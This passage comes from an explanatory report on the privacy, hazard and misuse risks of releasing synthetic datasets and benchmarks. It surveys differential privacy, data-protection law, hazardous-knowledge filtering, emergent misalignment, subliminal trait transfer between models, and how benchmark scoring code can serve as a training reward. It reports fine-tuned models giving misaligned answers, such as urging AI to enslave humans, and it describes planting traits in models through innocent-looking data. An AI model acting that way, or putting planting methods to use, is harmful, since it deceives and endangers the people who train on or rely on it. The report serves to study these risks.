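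$$\Pr[M(x) \in S] \le e^{\varepsilon} \Pr[M(x') \in S] + \delta.$$

Here $M$ could be the whole process of training a generator and drawing records from it. A smaller $\varepsilon$ (epsilon) means stronger protection. The term $\delta$ (delta) is a small allowance for outputs that break the main limit, and setting it to zero makes the guarantee easier to interpret.

Suppose an attacker thinks there is a 50% chance that Ann's record was in the data, which is the same as odds of 1 to 1. When he sees the output, Bayes' rule tells him to multiply his odds by a ratio: how probable this output was with Ann's record, divided by how probable it was without. Differential privacy caps that ratio at $e^{\varepsilon}$, so his odds can rise to at most $e^{\varepsilon}$ to 1. As a probability,

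$$P(\text{Ann was in the data} \mid \text{output}) \le \frac{e^{\varepsilon}}{1 + e^{\varepsilon}}.$$

The next table gives this limit for several values of $\varepsilon$, along with the limit for an attacker who starts out only 1% sure.

| $\varepsilon$ | Most the odds can grow | Highest certainty from a 50% start | Highest certainty from a 1% start |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.1 times | about 52% | 1.1% |
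| 1 | 2.7 times | 73% | 2.7% |
| 4 | 55 times | 98% | 36% |
| 10 | 22,026 times | 99.995% | 99.6% |

An epsilon of 0.1 leaves the attacker almost where he started, while an epsilon of 10 gives Ann practically no guarantee. The table shows upper limits on the attacker's success, so a real attack may do much worse, and a generator with an epsilon of 10 may leak very little in practice. But then the protection comes from something other than the guarantee. Readers therefore learn little from the label "differentially private" unless they also know epsilon.

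The people training a generator usually limit how much any single record can change the model at each step, then add random noise. The guarantee holds whatever others later do with the output, so they can release the generator itself or draw a billion rows from it without weakening Ann's protection.

### What the guarantee costs

Noise that hides a person's record also hides real patterns in the data. In *SYNBENCH*, Sun, Schlegel and colleagues (2025) measured this loss for synthetic text. They ran four differentially private methods on nine collections of medical, financial and legal documents, at epsilons of 0.5, 1, 2 and 4. They then trained classifiers on the synthetic documents and tested them on real ones.

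In one collection, the task was to label sentences from scientific papers with the features of cancer they describe. A classifier trained on the real sentences scored 71.7 out of 100. Trained on sentences from one of the generators without privacy protection, it scored 48.2. At an epsilon of 4 it scored 11.6, barely better than the 9.1 it would have got by always choosing the most common label. With another generator and a classifier specialised in biomedical text, the score fell less, from 44.1 without protection to 30.6 at an epsilon of 4. No method was best across all the collections, and one sometimes produced nothing usable at the strictest settings.

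These results are for fairly small collections of specialised text, with between 620 and about 10,300 documents. The same noise does much less damage to a simple table with millions of rows, because each person contributes only a small part of the data. The damage is greatest where data are scarce and unusual, which is often where researchers most want synthetic data.

Sun, Schlegel and colleagues also attacked the synthetic text and could detect membership to some extent even at strict privacy settings. In some cases the attack seemed to do better than the privacy guarantee should allow. They suggest this is probably because the language models behind the generators had already read some of the "private" documents during their original training. Differential privacy limits only what the generator learns from the private dataset afterwards. Collections that overlapped more with the models'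 original training text yielded better synthetic documents and more successful attacks, which is consistent with this explanation. Anyone who starts from a general language model therefore can't rely on epsilon alone unless they know that the model hasn't already seen the records.

Templ and colleagues point out that differential privacy also does not directly limit attribute inference, since the attacker exploits patterns that would be there with or without Ann's record. A hospital could publish records with a tiny epsilon that still show which habits go with which diseases among its patients, and an attacker who knows Ann's habits could use those patterns to infer her likely diseases.

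### Synthetic patients and synthetic genomes

Two papers with similar test results gave different answers to the NeurIPS safeguards question. Cho and colleagues trained their generator on records from two intensive-care databases, MIMIC-IV (62,704 patients) and eICU (143,812 patients), after setting aside 10% of each for testing. They then tried to identify which patients were in the training data by measuring how close the synthetic patients were to those in the training and test sets. The attack was right 49.8% of the time for MIMIC-IV and 49.7% for eICU, no better than chance. They answered N/A to the safeguards question, citing this result and their use of public datasets.

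This is a better answer than "the data are synthetic" because a reader can check it, but the test is weak evidence. The same attack scored between 49.9% and 50.2% against the paper's three rival generators, one of which was a type of diffusion model that Yao and colleagues attacked successfully. Either all four generators are safe or, perhaps more likely, the attack is too weak to detect a leak. Like DCR, it relies on distances, and overall accuracy is a poor guide to the risk for the most unusual patients.

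Calling the source data "public" also overstates how open they are. Sun, Schlegel and colleagues, who used MIMIC discharge summaries, list them as available only to credentialed users who sign a data use agreement. An open file of synthetic patients could therefore reach people who would be denied access to the original records. Cho and colleagues offer their code for download, and code alone contains no patient records, which would have been a stronger reason for an N/A than the attack.

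In *HELICS*, Abdel-Azim and Lin (2026) trained a generator of synthetic genomes on more than 417,000 participants in UK Biobank, a large British health study. In the first of several checks for copying, they tested whether the distance to the nearest synthetic genome could separate people in the training set from 10,000 people they had held back. For chromosome 15, the AUC was within 0.01 of 0.5, the level expected by chance. Across all 22 chromosomes, the average deviation from 0.5 was 0.013 for their main model and 0.030 for a version trained only on participants of white British background.

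They also used software that estimates family relationships from DNA to look for synthetic genomes that seemed closely related to someone in the training set. They found no apparent first- or second-degree relatives, such as parents, children or siblings. More distant matches to the training set were rarer among the synthetic genomes than among the held-back participants. This is a good test for genomes, because a partial copy of someone's DNA would look like a relative.

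Despite these results, Abdel-Azim and Lin withheld the trained generator. They describe their checks as proxies for memorisation, not formal guarantees. They also explain that access restrictions prevent them from redistributing participants' genomes or individual-level data derived from those genomes, so their caution was not entirely voluntary. They did release the code, which lets researchers with their own access to UK Biobank retrain the generator.

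Withholding the generator still seems right here, because a better attack may appear next year and a genome stays sensitive for life. A genome also reveals information about the person's relatives, who never agreed to take part. But withholding the generator means other researchers can't use or inspect it unless they get access to the biobank and pay for the training.

### When the law treats records as anonymous

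European and American privacy law have their own tests, and neither depends on whether a record is artificial. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers information about an identifiable person, but not anonymous information. Under recital 26, whether someone is identifiable depends on all the "means reasonably likely to be used" to identify them, by the data holder or by anyone else, given the cost, time and available technology. An attack that would take a decade of computing probably doesn't make a file personal data, but one that an insurer could run in an afternoon might.

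In *EDPS v SRB*, decided on 4 September 2025, the EU's Court of Justice considered who must be able to identify a person for data to count as personal. The Single Resolution Board (SRB), which deals with failing banks, had collected comments from shareholders and creditors of the Spanish bank Banco Popular. It sent some of the comments to the consultancy Deloitte with codes in place of names, and kept the key. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) objected that the SRB should have told people that Deloitte might receive their data.

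The Court held that coded data may be anonymous for a recipient who has no reasonable way to identify the people concerned, while remaining personal data for the sender. But it judged the SRB's duty to inform people from the SRB's own position when it collected the comments. The SRB could identify the people concerned, so the duty applied whether or not Deloitte could identify them.

The case was about coded comments, but its reasoning probably applies to synthetic records too. A synthetic file might be personal data for the hospital that holds the original records but anonymous for a university that does not have them. This helps a hospital that shares the file with a few known recipients under contract. It helps much less when anyone can download the file, because the recipients then include anyone with inside knowledge, such as the neighbour who knows about the very old patient.

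European law does not define "reasonably likely" in terms of an AUC or epsilon value. Yao and colleagues want publishers to support claims of legal anonymity with membership attacks instead of distance tests. That would be an improvement, but a successful attack would not settle the legal question, because the attacker in these experiments already has the target's record, knows who she is, and learns only that she was in the data. That plainly reveals something about her if the data came from an addiction clinic, but almost nothing if they came from a general household survey.

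In the United States, the privacy rule under the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA) applies to health care providers, insurers and their contractors. They can treat health data as de-identified in two ways. One is to remove 18 types of identifier, such as names, and to have no actual knowledge that the remaining data could identify someone. This method also requires ages above 89 to be grouped into a single category of 90 or older. In the invented hospital, the last synthetic row would become "90 or older, HIV", and the neighbour could still learn just as much from it.

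The other way is expert determination, in which someone with suitable statistical knowledge determines that the risk is "very small" that an anticipated recipient could identify a person from the data, alone or together with other reasonably available information. The US health department has set no number for "very small", so experts may disagree about the same file. But the expert must consider who will receive the data and what else they might know. The expert must also document the methods and results that justify the conclusion, while a NeurIPS author who answers N/A needs to write only a sentence.

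## Can a model learn harm from artificial data?

A dataset that reveals nobody's private information can still cause harm if someone trains a model on it. The model may learn dangerous facts, start behaving badly because the examples show bad behaviour, or take on a trait of the model that wrote the data. A careful reader can find dangerous facts in the data, and usually bad examples too, but the data may contain no visible sign of an inherited trait.

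### Dangerous knowledge

A model can learn a true fact just as well from an invented lecture as from a real one, so a file's content affects the knowledge a model gains more than the file's origin does. Researchers can measure the effect of hazardous content by removing it from a model's training data and testing what knowledge the model then lacks.

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, trained several language models that were identical except for their training data. Each had 6.9 billion parameters, or weights, and learned from 550 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). One model got all the text. For the others, the team first removed documents that seemed relevant to biological weapons:

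1. A language model read 24,453 documents on hazardous biology and listed their key terms.
2. A program searched all the training text for those terms. About 91% of documents contained too few of them to matter, and these stayed in.
3. The stricter filter removed all the rest, which came to 8.4% of documents in the main stage of training and 9.4% in a shorter final stage.
4. A milder filter sent the suspect documents from the final stage to a classifier, a small model that recognises hazardous text, and removed only what the classifier flagged (5% of documents in that stage).

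O'Brien and colleagues then tested the models on WMDP-Bio, a set of multiple-choice questions about facts that are harmless in themselves but close to dangerous ones. A model can get 46% right by always picking the longest of the four answers, compared with 25% by guessing at random. The team therefore threw out questions that other models could answer from the choices alone, and added a version that never shows the model the choices together. Filtering had removed less than a tenth of the documents, but the filtered models did no better than chance on that version. They did about as well as the unfiltered model on general knowledge and common sense.

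The filtered models also showed substantial resistance to learning about hazardous biology later, even after 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on about 300 million tokens of the kind of text that had been filtered out. Safeguards added to a finished model usually fail within a few hundred steps of fine-tuning. One of these, circuit breaking, scrambles a model's processing of dangerous topics. It failed quickly even when the team fine-tuned the model on ordinary Wikipedia text, while the filtered models learned nothing about hazardous biology from the same text.

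A small synthetic dataset could still do harm, even though 300 million tokens did not easily fill the gap, because a model can use a document it wasn't trained on. When O'Brien and colleagues put a relevant scientific abstract in the prompt, the filtered models answered questions about it well. A synthetic handbook of dangerous procedures could therefore help a misuser on the day of its release, before any model is trained on it. In that case the danger comes from the handbook, and the model may not add much, because, as the team notes, someone who can search for hazardous text can also read it without a model's help.

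O'Brien and colleagues also tried teaching models false biology. They asked Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Anthropic's language model, to rewrite the hazardous documents to include errors, and mixed the results into the final stage of training. They found no convincing benefit over filtering alone, and the false documents often raised the filtered models' scores. They suspect that the biology-themed text helped the models exploit shortcuts in the test without teaching them any true facts. Even so, researchers who release deliberately falsified hazardous material should be cautious about calling it harmless, because the rewriting may have left some true details.

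These were small models by current standards, and WMDP-Bio tests recall of facts, which is a long way from skill in a laboratory. The experiments still support a simple check for synthetic text, which is to look at what is in it. (With artificial molecules and proteins, the items themselves may be dangerous.)

### Bad conduct from narrow examples

A dataset can contain no dangerous facts and still make a model behave worse. In emergent misalignment, fine-tuning a model on one narrow kind of bad behaviour leads it to behave badly on unrelated subjects. Betley and colleagues discovered this in 2025 and published their results in *Nature* in January 2026.

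Researchers fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 synthetic coding tasks whose answers contained security holes. According to Nature Asia's *Misaligned LLMs may spread bad behaviour across tasks* (2026), a press release about the paper, the fine-tuned model wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time. It also gave misaligned answers to about 20% of a set of questions unrelated to code, compared with 0% for the original model. For example, one response to a request for philosophical thoughts suggested that AI should enslave humans.

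*Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) recounts two controls that help show what caused this. The effect did not appear after fine-tuning on secure code, or on insecure code that the examples framed as educational. So the vulnerable code can't be the whole explanation, and the apparent purpose of the exchange seems to matter too.

The 20% figure comes from eight questions that Betley and colleagues selected because the answers were interesting. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) points out that the rate was 6% on 48 questions chosen in advance. That is still far too high for a product, but most of the model's answers were unremarkable.

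Training on wrong advice has the same effect as training on insecure code. For *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025), a team at OpenAI used GPT-4o to write 6,000 user questions in each of eight subjects, including health, law, personal finance and car maintenance. GPT-4o also wrote a correct answer, an obviously wrong answer and a subtly wrong answer to each question. Fine-tuning on the wrong answers made models broadly misaligned, slightly more so when the errors were subtle, while fine-tuning on the correct answers did not. When asked for ten ways to make money quickly, one model fine-tuned on bad advice about cars began its list with robbing a bank, starting a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting.

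Synthetic data may cause broad misalignment more readily than real data. When Wang and colleagues fine-tuned models on text that people had written, broad misalignment appeared only if the fine-tuned model had become slightly incoherent or the original model was already slightly misaligned. One possible reason is that a model told to give bad answers leaves traces of that instruction throughout its text. But this can't be the only cause, because Wang and colleagues also produced broad misalignment with reinforcement learning, which trains a model only on scores for its own answers.

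The damage was easy to undo in at least one case, where about 200 good examples were enough to suppress the misalignment of a model fine-tuned on insecure code.

### Why a few bad examples spread

Wang and colleagues looked for the cause inside the model using a sparse autoencoder, a tool that splits a model's internal activity into many separate features. They searched for features that became more active after fine-tuning. One of these, which they call a "toxic persona", had the strongest control over misalignment. Turning it up made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and turning it down made the misaligned models behave better. On this account, the model has already learned how villains talk, and the bad examples bring that out rather than teach it to be a villain.

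Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, looked for the origin of such features. In four open models, they found that strengthening a single feature could produce misaligned answers up to 62% of the time. They then searched a million web documents for text that matched the features and found recurring stories about villains and domination. If they are right, removing hazardous facts from training data would not prevent emergent misalignment, because ordinary fiction also contributes to it.

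Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* that emergent misalignment is ordinary generalisation, not a switch to an evil character, and that researchers can predict it before training. They took 822 real user prompts and measured how close each was to the fine-tuning data in the original model's internal representation. After fine-tuning, closer prompts tended to draw more evil answers, with an average correlation between distance and evil of −0.73 across 12 combinations of model and dataset. A model that was only instructed to act evil did not show this pattern.

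The two accounts conflict less than their authors suggest, since a villainous feature could be most active on prompts that resemble the training data. Li and colleagues also averaged their prompts in groups of up to 20, which probably makes the pattern look more consistent than it would for single prompts.

Their most useful finding for someone about to release data is that format affects the risk. They rewrote advice as code, and code as advice, while keeping the content the same, and the code versions produced about half as much misalignment on average. So a publisher can't judge this risk from the content alone. Harmless content can also cause emergent misalignment. Other researchers have produced it with examples of unpopular taste, such as a fondness for out-of-tune recorder solos, which few reviewers would flag.

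### How common is it?

Any fine-tuning can make a model's behaviour slightly worse, so Schreiber and Goldstein compared each model fine-tuned on insecure code with a copy fine-tuned on secure code, and counted only a significant difference between the two. They reproduced the effect in GPT-4o. Of 12 open models, however, only two, with 235 billion and 671 billion parameters, showed it in both runs. Three others showed it in one run.

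The evidence for the size threshold is mixed. Li and colleagues worked mostly with models of 27 to 32 billion parameters and found considerable misalignment, though they used other datasets as well as insecure code. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) lists demonstrations of misalignment in four families of open models. Schreiber and Goldstein cite earlier work in which bad medical advice misaligned a 32-billion-parameter model about 42% of the time, while insecure code had no effect.

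When misalignment appeared, it came late in training. The models had learned, on average, 93% of the coding task before their answers outside that task went wrong. Stopping training early avoided the problem in five of seven cases and kept at least 90% of the coding skill, but this only helps people who know to look for misalignment.

### Numbers that carry a preference for owls

In both of these routes, the cause is visible in the data, but in subliminal learning, a student model picks up a trait of its teacher from data with no apparent connection to that trait. *Subliminal Learning* (Cloud, Le and colleagues, 2025) first described the effect, and *Nature* published the paper in April 2026.

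Their main experiment goes as follows:

1. The researchers take a model and instruct it to love owls. This is the teacher.
2. They ask the teacher to continue sequences of random numbers, such as 285, 574, 384.
3. They discard any answer that isn't purely numbers in the right format.
4. They fine-tune a fresh copy of the same model on 10,000 of the remaining answers. This is the student, and it never sees the instruction about owls.
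5. They ask the student for its favourite animal, in many different wordings.

For the control, they do the same with numbers from a teacher given no instruction about animals. Nature Asia's *LLM traits can leak into other models through hidden signals in data* (2026) reports that, with OpenAI's GPT-4.1, students named the teacher's favourite animal or tree more than 60% of the time, compared with 12% for the control.

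The format filter removed between 23% and 38% of the answers, according to a later paper by Vo and colleagues. Cloud and colleagues also inspected many of the surviving sequences by hand and asked language models to find the hidden trait, but neither method worked reliably.

More serious traits also passed from teacher to student. A student trained on a misaligned teacher's numbers began to give harmful answers too, even after the researchers had removed numbers with bad associations, such as 666. Code and written-out mathematical reasoning could also carry traits, although the researchers had kept only reasoning that was correct and looked harmless.

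Transmission mostly failed when teacher and student were based on different models. Numbers generated by GPT-4.1 nano influenced another copy of GPT-4.1 nano but not Alibaba's Qwen2.5. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o, however, influenced each other, probably because OpenAI had trained both from the same starting point. This suggests that the numbers contain a pattern that affects only similar models, rather than a coded message about owls that any reader could learn to decipher.

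### Why the starting point matters

Cloud and colleagues proved a theorem about this, and a simplified version of the argument is short. Let $\theta_0$ be the parameters that the teacher and the student start from. Learning the trait moves the teacher's parameters by $D$. Let $f$ be a model's outputs on the number task and $J$ its Jacobian at $\theta_0$, which is a table of how much each output changes when each parameter changes a little. For a small $D$, the teacher's outputs are approximately

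$$f(\theta_0 + D) \approx f(\theta_0) + JD.$$

The student starts from $\theta_0$ and learns to imitate these outputs by reducing the squared difference between them and its own. Gradient descent, the usual training method, changes its parameters by a small step

$$\Delta = \eta\, J^{\top} J D,$$

where $\eta$ is a small positive number that sets the size of the step. To see whether the student has moved in the teacher's direction, take the inner product of the two changes:

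$$D \cdot \Delta = \eta\, D^{\top} J^{\top} J D = \eta\, |JD|^2 \ge 0.$$

A square is never negative, so the student can't move away from the teacher, whatever the task. It moves towards the teacher unless $JD$ is zero, which would mean the trait has no effect on the numbers.

Suppose a tiny model has two parameters, $a$ and $b$. It writes the number $a + b/2$, and a higher $b$ also makes it more likely to answer "owl". Training the teacher to answer "owl" raises its $b$ by 2, so its number goes up by 1. The student's number is now 1 too low, and training on the teacher's number adjusts both of the student's parameters. With $\eta = 0.1$, $a$ rises by 0.1 and $b$ by 0.05. The student is now slightly more likely to answer "owl", although it was trained only on a number.

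Now suppose a different model writes $a - b/2$. Training also has to raise this model's number, but here that means lowering $b$, so imitating the same teacher makes the model less likely to say "owl". With a different starting point, imitation could either strengthen or weaken the trait.

The argument covers only one small step, whereas real training takes many. It doesn't show how far the student moves towards the teacher, and in the example most of the movement was in $a$, which the teacher hadn't changed. It also depends on the trait being in the teacher's parameters, but in the owl experiment the trait came from an instruction. Finally, it gives a reason to expect transmission between models with a shared starting point, but it doesn't rule out transmission between others.

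### What later experiments found

Ordinary prose can probably carry a trait if numbers can. In *You Didn't Have to Say It like That*, Gisler, He and Qiu (2026) instructed GPT-4.1 nano to love a particular animal and had it paraphrase 1,000 sentences on other subjects. A second model rejected any paraphrase that strayed from the original meaning. Student models trained on the paraphrases named dolphins 19 percentage points more often than control students, and eagles 11 points more often. The effect was small for elephants and wolves, and not statistically significant for owls.

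Gisler and colleagues then gave the teachers sentences that insulted their favourite animal, such as a claim that dolphins are vicious bullies. Students still became 18 percentage points more likely to name dolphins as their favourite. A publisher who read these sentences would expect them to make students less likely to name dolphins, if they had any effect.

Open models give less consistent results. *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models* (van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría, 2026) found a clear effect in Qwen2.5, a weaker one in Google's Gemma 3 and almost none in Mistral's Ministral. The effect also varied by trait. After training on numbers from a teacher that favoured Donald Trump, Qwen's rate of mentioning him rose from 0.06% to 78%, but it became less likely to name elephants, dogs or tigers after training on numbers meant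 to promote those animals. Training on chess moves could also pass on a preference, though usually less effectively than training on numbers.

The strongest challenge comes from *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026). LoRA fine-tunes a model with little compute by training a small add-on and leaving the original parameters unchanged. A setting called the rank determines how much the add-on can express. Nief and colleagues varied the rank in Qwen2.5 and measured how often students named wolves, which the original model did 8.9% of the time. They also tested each student with and without its training system prompt, a standing instruction at the start of every conversation.

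| LoRA rank | Named wolves, same system prompt as in training | Named wolves, no system prompt |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.0% | 11.4% |
| 8 | 20.8% | 12.9% |
| 32 | 50.4% | 12.9% |
| 64 | 46.3% | 12.8% |
| 256 | 22.0% | 10.7% |

The effect peaked at an intermediate rank and almost vanished without the system prompt, which described the model only as Qwen, a helpful assistant made by Alibaba Cloud. It disappeared when Nief and colleagues fine-tuned all the model's parameters. They conclude that subliminal learning is fragile. But it can be very strong under some conditions. When the system prompt called the model ChatGPT in both training and testing, students named wolves up to 98% of the time.

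Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, found transmission without LoRA, so "artifact" is probably too strong a word. They also found transmission between models with different starting points. They trained many students under various settings and counted how often a student beat every control student at naming the teacher's animal.

| Teacher and student | Students that beat every control | Median gain among those students |
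|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Same starting point, training data in a different order | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Different starting point and order | 19% | 0.8 points |
| Different architecture | 14% | 2.5 points |

All of these shares are well above chance, so a shared starting point isn't necessary, though it makes the effect much larger. Most of these models had only 160 million parameters, and some of the longer training runs made their ordinary language worse, so the results may not carry over to the models people use.

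Tang and colleagues also traced part of the hidden signal to how often each number appears. When they replaced the teacher's sequences with random numbers drawn at the same frequencies, the small Pythia models still picked up 40% to 92% of the preference. A slight excess of certain numbers may be impossible to notice in one sequence but add up over thousands. This would fit a result from van der Weijden and colleagues, who trained a simple classifier to tell ordinary sequences from those of a teacher that preferred pandas. It achieved an AUC of 0.53, barely better than guessing.

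In *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression*, Vo, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) tested whether a trait survives when students become teachers in turn. They built chains of ten generations, each trained on numbers from the one before. The first teachers mentioned owls in every answer about animals. Their students did so 55.6% of the time, and the tenth generation 21.1%. The original model never did in 300 answers. The trait therefore fades but can last for many generations. These rates may be higher than usual because the researchers picked two of the three teachers for producing plenty of usable numbers.

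### Inheriting a trait by accident

A research team that releases chatbot-written data usually doesn't intend to pass on the chatbot's traits, and the experiments suggest that there is often little to pass on, at least to copies of the same chatbot. An unmodified teacher has no special trait to transmit to a copy of itself, and the owl experiment used this pairing as its control. If the student is a different model, transmission through numbers is usually weak. Prose may be less safe. Tang and colleagues cite two studies in which preferences passed between different model families through filtered text.

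The risk is greatest when the teacher is an altered version of a model that other people are likely to train. For example, a team might fine-tune a popular open model to cheat on coding tests, ask it for a thousand worked solutions, and publish the ones that look honest. Cloud and colleagues warn of a similar problem inside companies that train models on each other's reasoning. A publisher can reduce the risk with almost no effort by stating which model wrote the data, what instructions it was given, and whether anyone had fine-tuned it. Gisler and colleagues similarly suggest tracking where data come from and testing the teacher directly.

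Testing the student is harder because the trait it acquires may differ from the teacher's. Zhao and Zhong (2026), in *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning*, gave teachers a favourite colour, city or animal and measured how the students' preferences changed across 30 alternatives. In 75% of cases, another answer gained more than the teacher's favourite. For example, a teacher that favoured emerald could increase a student's preference for green more than its preference for emerald.

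Emergent misalignment can also happen by accident. A collection of wrong medical answers is useful for teaching a model to spot errors, but someone who trains a model on it without the labels that mark the answers as wrong could get a model that gives bad advice on other subjects too. A clear warning in the documentation would probably prevent most such accidents.

### Planting a trait on purpose

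A warning won't stop someone who wants a malicious model. But that person gains little from other people's flawed datasets, because they can easily generate their own. Wang and colleagues got thousands of bad answers by asking GPT-4o for them. Releasing one more set of wrong answers about car maintenance therefore adds little risk. Deliberate misuse is more worrying when one person plants a trait and someone else trains the model.

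There is good laboratory evidence that a trait can be deliberately planted in a model through its training data. In every subliminal learning experiment, researchers gave a teacher model a trait on purpose and passed it to a student through data that looked innocent. In some of them, the trait was misalignment. But the researchers also chose the student, the fine-tuning method and usually the system prompt. An outsider who publishes a dataset for strangers to use controls none of these, and a mismatch in any one of them may make the effect disappear. Nief and colleagues mention malicious use as a concern but consider the channel unstable. None of these papers reports anyone planting a trait this way outside an experiment.

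Planting harmful behavior through visibly bad examples is more dependable, but easier to catch. A reader with some expertise can tell that advice is wrong or code is insecure, though subtle errors take more effort to find.

A test of the finished model could also miss a hidden trait. When Vo and colleagues removed the system prompt, their tenth-generation students stopped mentioning owls, but measurements of the models' internal activity still showed the trait on every prompt. That is encouraging for detecting planted traits this way. However, the researchers had built their measurement from other models they knew had the trait, and someone checking an unfamiliar dataset wouldn't know what to look for.

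Most of the usual safeguards don't address planting, because they protect the public from the people who download a release. In planting, the publisher or someone who supplied it with data harms the people who download the release, so gated access would only tell the culprit who the victims are.

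## Can tests and benchmarks be misused?

Unlike a planted dataset, which harms the people who download it, a test or benchmark usually raises concerns about what those people might do with it. A benchmark normally consists of several files with quite different potential for misuse, so the risk depends on which ones they get.

### The parts of a test

Consider again an invented benchmark that measures whether an AI system can break into made-up office networks. It has five parts.

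| Part | In the invented benchmark | What a misuser could gain |
|---|---|---|
| Questions | "Get the payroll file from this network" | Ideas about what to try |
| Reference answers | A working route into each network | Instructions |
| Scoring code | A program that checks whether the model got the file | A way to tell good attempts from bad ones without an expert |
| Transcripts | Records of everything each model tried | Worked attacks, perhaps including some the researchers had not thought of |
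| Environment | Software that runs the made-up networks | A place to practise, or to train a model |

The questions are usually the least dangerous part of a benchmark, but a detailed question can reveal most of a method, for example by describing a nearly successful experiment and asking for the missing step. The reference answers are the most obvious thing to protect. A team can keep them on its own server and score other people's submissions there, which is a form of hosted access.

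Scoring code is harmless if it only checks multiple-choice answers against a key. But a program that rates how convincing a phishing email is would also let a fraudster pick the best of a thousand drafts.

Transcripts are easy to overlook, and their risk depends on the model as well as the questions. A stronger model's transcripts may contain working attacks even if a weak model's transcripts on the same questions contain only failed attempts. Researchers who add new transcripts to an old benchmark therefore need to reassess the risk.

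An environment can also cause harm when nobody misuses it. In 2026, models being tested on cybersecurity tasks accidentally reached real organisations' systems. A model given an artificial task may therefore still be able to affect real systems.

### When a score becomes a reward

Someone with the scoring code can get better results from a model without training it. Suppose a model breaks into a test network in 2% of its attempts. If a misuser runs it 200 times and uses the scoring code to pick out the successes, the chance of at least one is $1 - 0.98^{200}$, or about 98%. This is less useful against a real company, because the network's defenders could see all 200 attempts.

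Training gets around this limit, because the model keeps what it learns. In reinforcement learning, a test's score becomes a reward:

1. The model attempts a task many times.
2. The scoring code gives each attempt a number.
3. The training program makes the choices in better-than-average attempts more likely, and the choices in worse ones less likely.
4. The process repeats over many tasks.

It makes no difference to this procedure whether somebody wrote the tasks for testing or for training.

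Some tests are much better for training than others, as a simplified model shows. Let one parameter $\theta$ determine the model's chance of success, $p = 1/(1 + e^{-\theta})$, and let a success earn a reward of 1 and a failure 0. The average reward is then $p$, and it rises with $\theta$ at the rate

$$\frac{dp}{d\theta} = p(1 - p).$$

The rate is 0.25 when the model succeeds half the time, about 0.02 when it succeeds 2% of the time, and almost zero when it practically never succeeds. A test that is far too hard for a model is therefore nearly useless for training it, unless the scorer gives partial credit. If each stage of a break-in earns a point, a model that never gets the payroll file can still improve. Evaluators have good reason to give partial credit, since it lets them tell weak models apart, but it also makes the test a better training tool.

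A few thousand multiple-choice questions are poor training material, because the model can memorise the answer letters. An environment that can generate new tasks is much more useful.

Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives recent evidence of how well this kind of training works. The company reports training an open-weight model on more than 100 million of the model's own attempts at tasks over four weeks, using about 10,500 graphics processors. The model kept improving as the company used more computing power, with no sign of a plateau. These are the company's own results, and the training was aimed at ordinary coding, reasoning and office work. Few misusers could afford training on that scale, but they might not need it to improve an existing model at one narrow task.

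NeurIPS now treats such environments as contributions to evaluation. According to its call for papers, the 2026 Evaluations & Datasets track (formerly Datasets & Benchmarks) accepts "data generators and reinforcement learning environments". In the post introducing the new name, NeurIPS (2026) includes training and fine-tuning resources in its definition of evaluation if authors explain how to assess the resulting models. It also welcomes datasets meant mainly for training if authors show that the data improves something measurable, such as task performance.

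An author can therefore truthfully call a release an evaluation contribution even when its purpose is to make models better at a task. This weakens the argument that a release is safe because it "only evaluates". Whether the release can also train a model is a separate question, which authors can usually answer by checking whether a program can score attempts and how many different tasks the environment provides.

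### WMDP: public questions near the danger

The Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy benchmark (WMDP), released in 2024, was an early attempt to publish a test of dangerous knowledge without publishing the knowledge itself. *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) reports 4,157 multiple-choice questions on biology, cybersecurity and chemistry, though other papers cite 3,668. The benchmark cost more than $200,000 to develop. O'Brien and colleagues used its biology questions to test their filtered models.

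Li, Pan and colleagues chose questions that were close to the most dangerous knowledge but did not ask for it. Some cover what a person would have to understand before learning something more dangerous. Others cover neighbouring topics or single components of a weapon. A model that knows none of this probably can't help much with the weapon itself. But a model with a high score may still be unable to combine the facts into a plan.

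The vetting had several stages:

1. Academics and technical consultants wrote the questions, and at least two experts from different organisations checked each one for quality.
2. Experts flagged questions that they considered sensitive, and the team removed them.
3. For biology and chemistry, where most of the concerns lay, two further experts judged whether each question was sensitive.
4. The team assessed the whole benchmark against US export controls, with help from outside lawyers.

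The team withheld 122 sensitive biology questions and used them to check whether the public questions were a good substitute. They applied unlearning, which is fine-tuning meant to remove particular knowledge, to two open models. One model's score on the public biology questions fell from 65.5% to 29.3%, and the other's from 76.3% to 30.9%. Guessing would score 25%. Both before and after unlearning, the models scored about as well on the withheld questions as on the public ones.

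This is good evidence that the substitute works, although it comes from two models and one unlearning method. It also means that someone trying to teach a model dangerous biology could use the public questions to measure progress. The added risk is probably small, since anyone with a suitable textbook could write a rough version of the same test.

Some of the material that accompanies WMDP is available only on request. To remove knowledge from a model, researchers need text that contains it, so for biology the team collected the scientific papers behind the questions. The Center for AI Safety (CAIS) and SecureBio, a group that works on preventing pandemics, share this collection through a request form, *Access to CAIS & SecureBio WMDP-Bio Unlearning Forget Corpora*. Applicants give their affiliations, name their collaborators and agree not to pass the collection on without permission. The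 papers came from PubMed, a public database of biomedical research, so the form mainly protects the selection, which would save a novice from having to work out which papers matter.

### The Virology Capabilities Test: hard questions behind a gate

A multiple-choice test of facts can miss much of what a laboratory scientist knows, such as why a batch of cells died. SecureBio built the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), released in 2025, to measure this kind of troubleshooting. According to SecureBio's *AIs can provide expert-level virology assistance*, 68 virologists contributed more than 500 questions from their own experience. Each question describes a problem in an experiment, often with an image, and asks what went wrong or what to do next.

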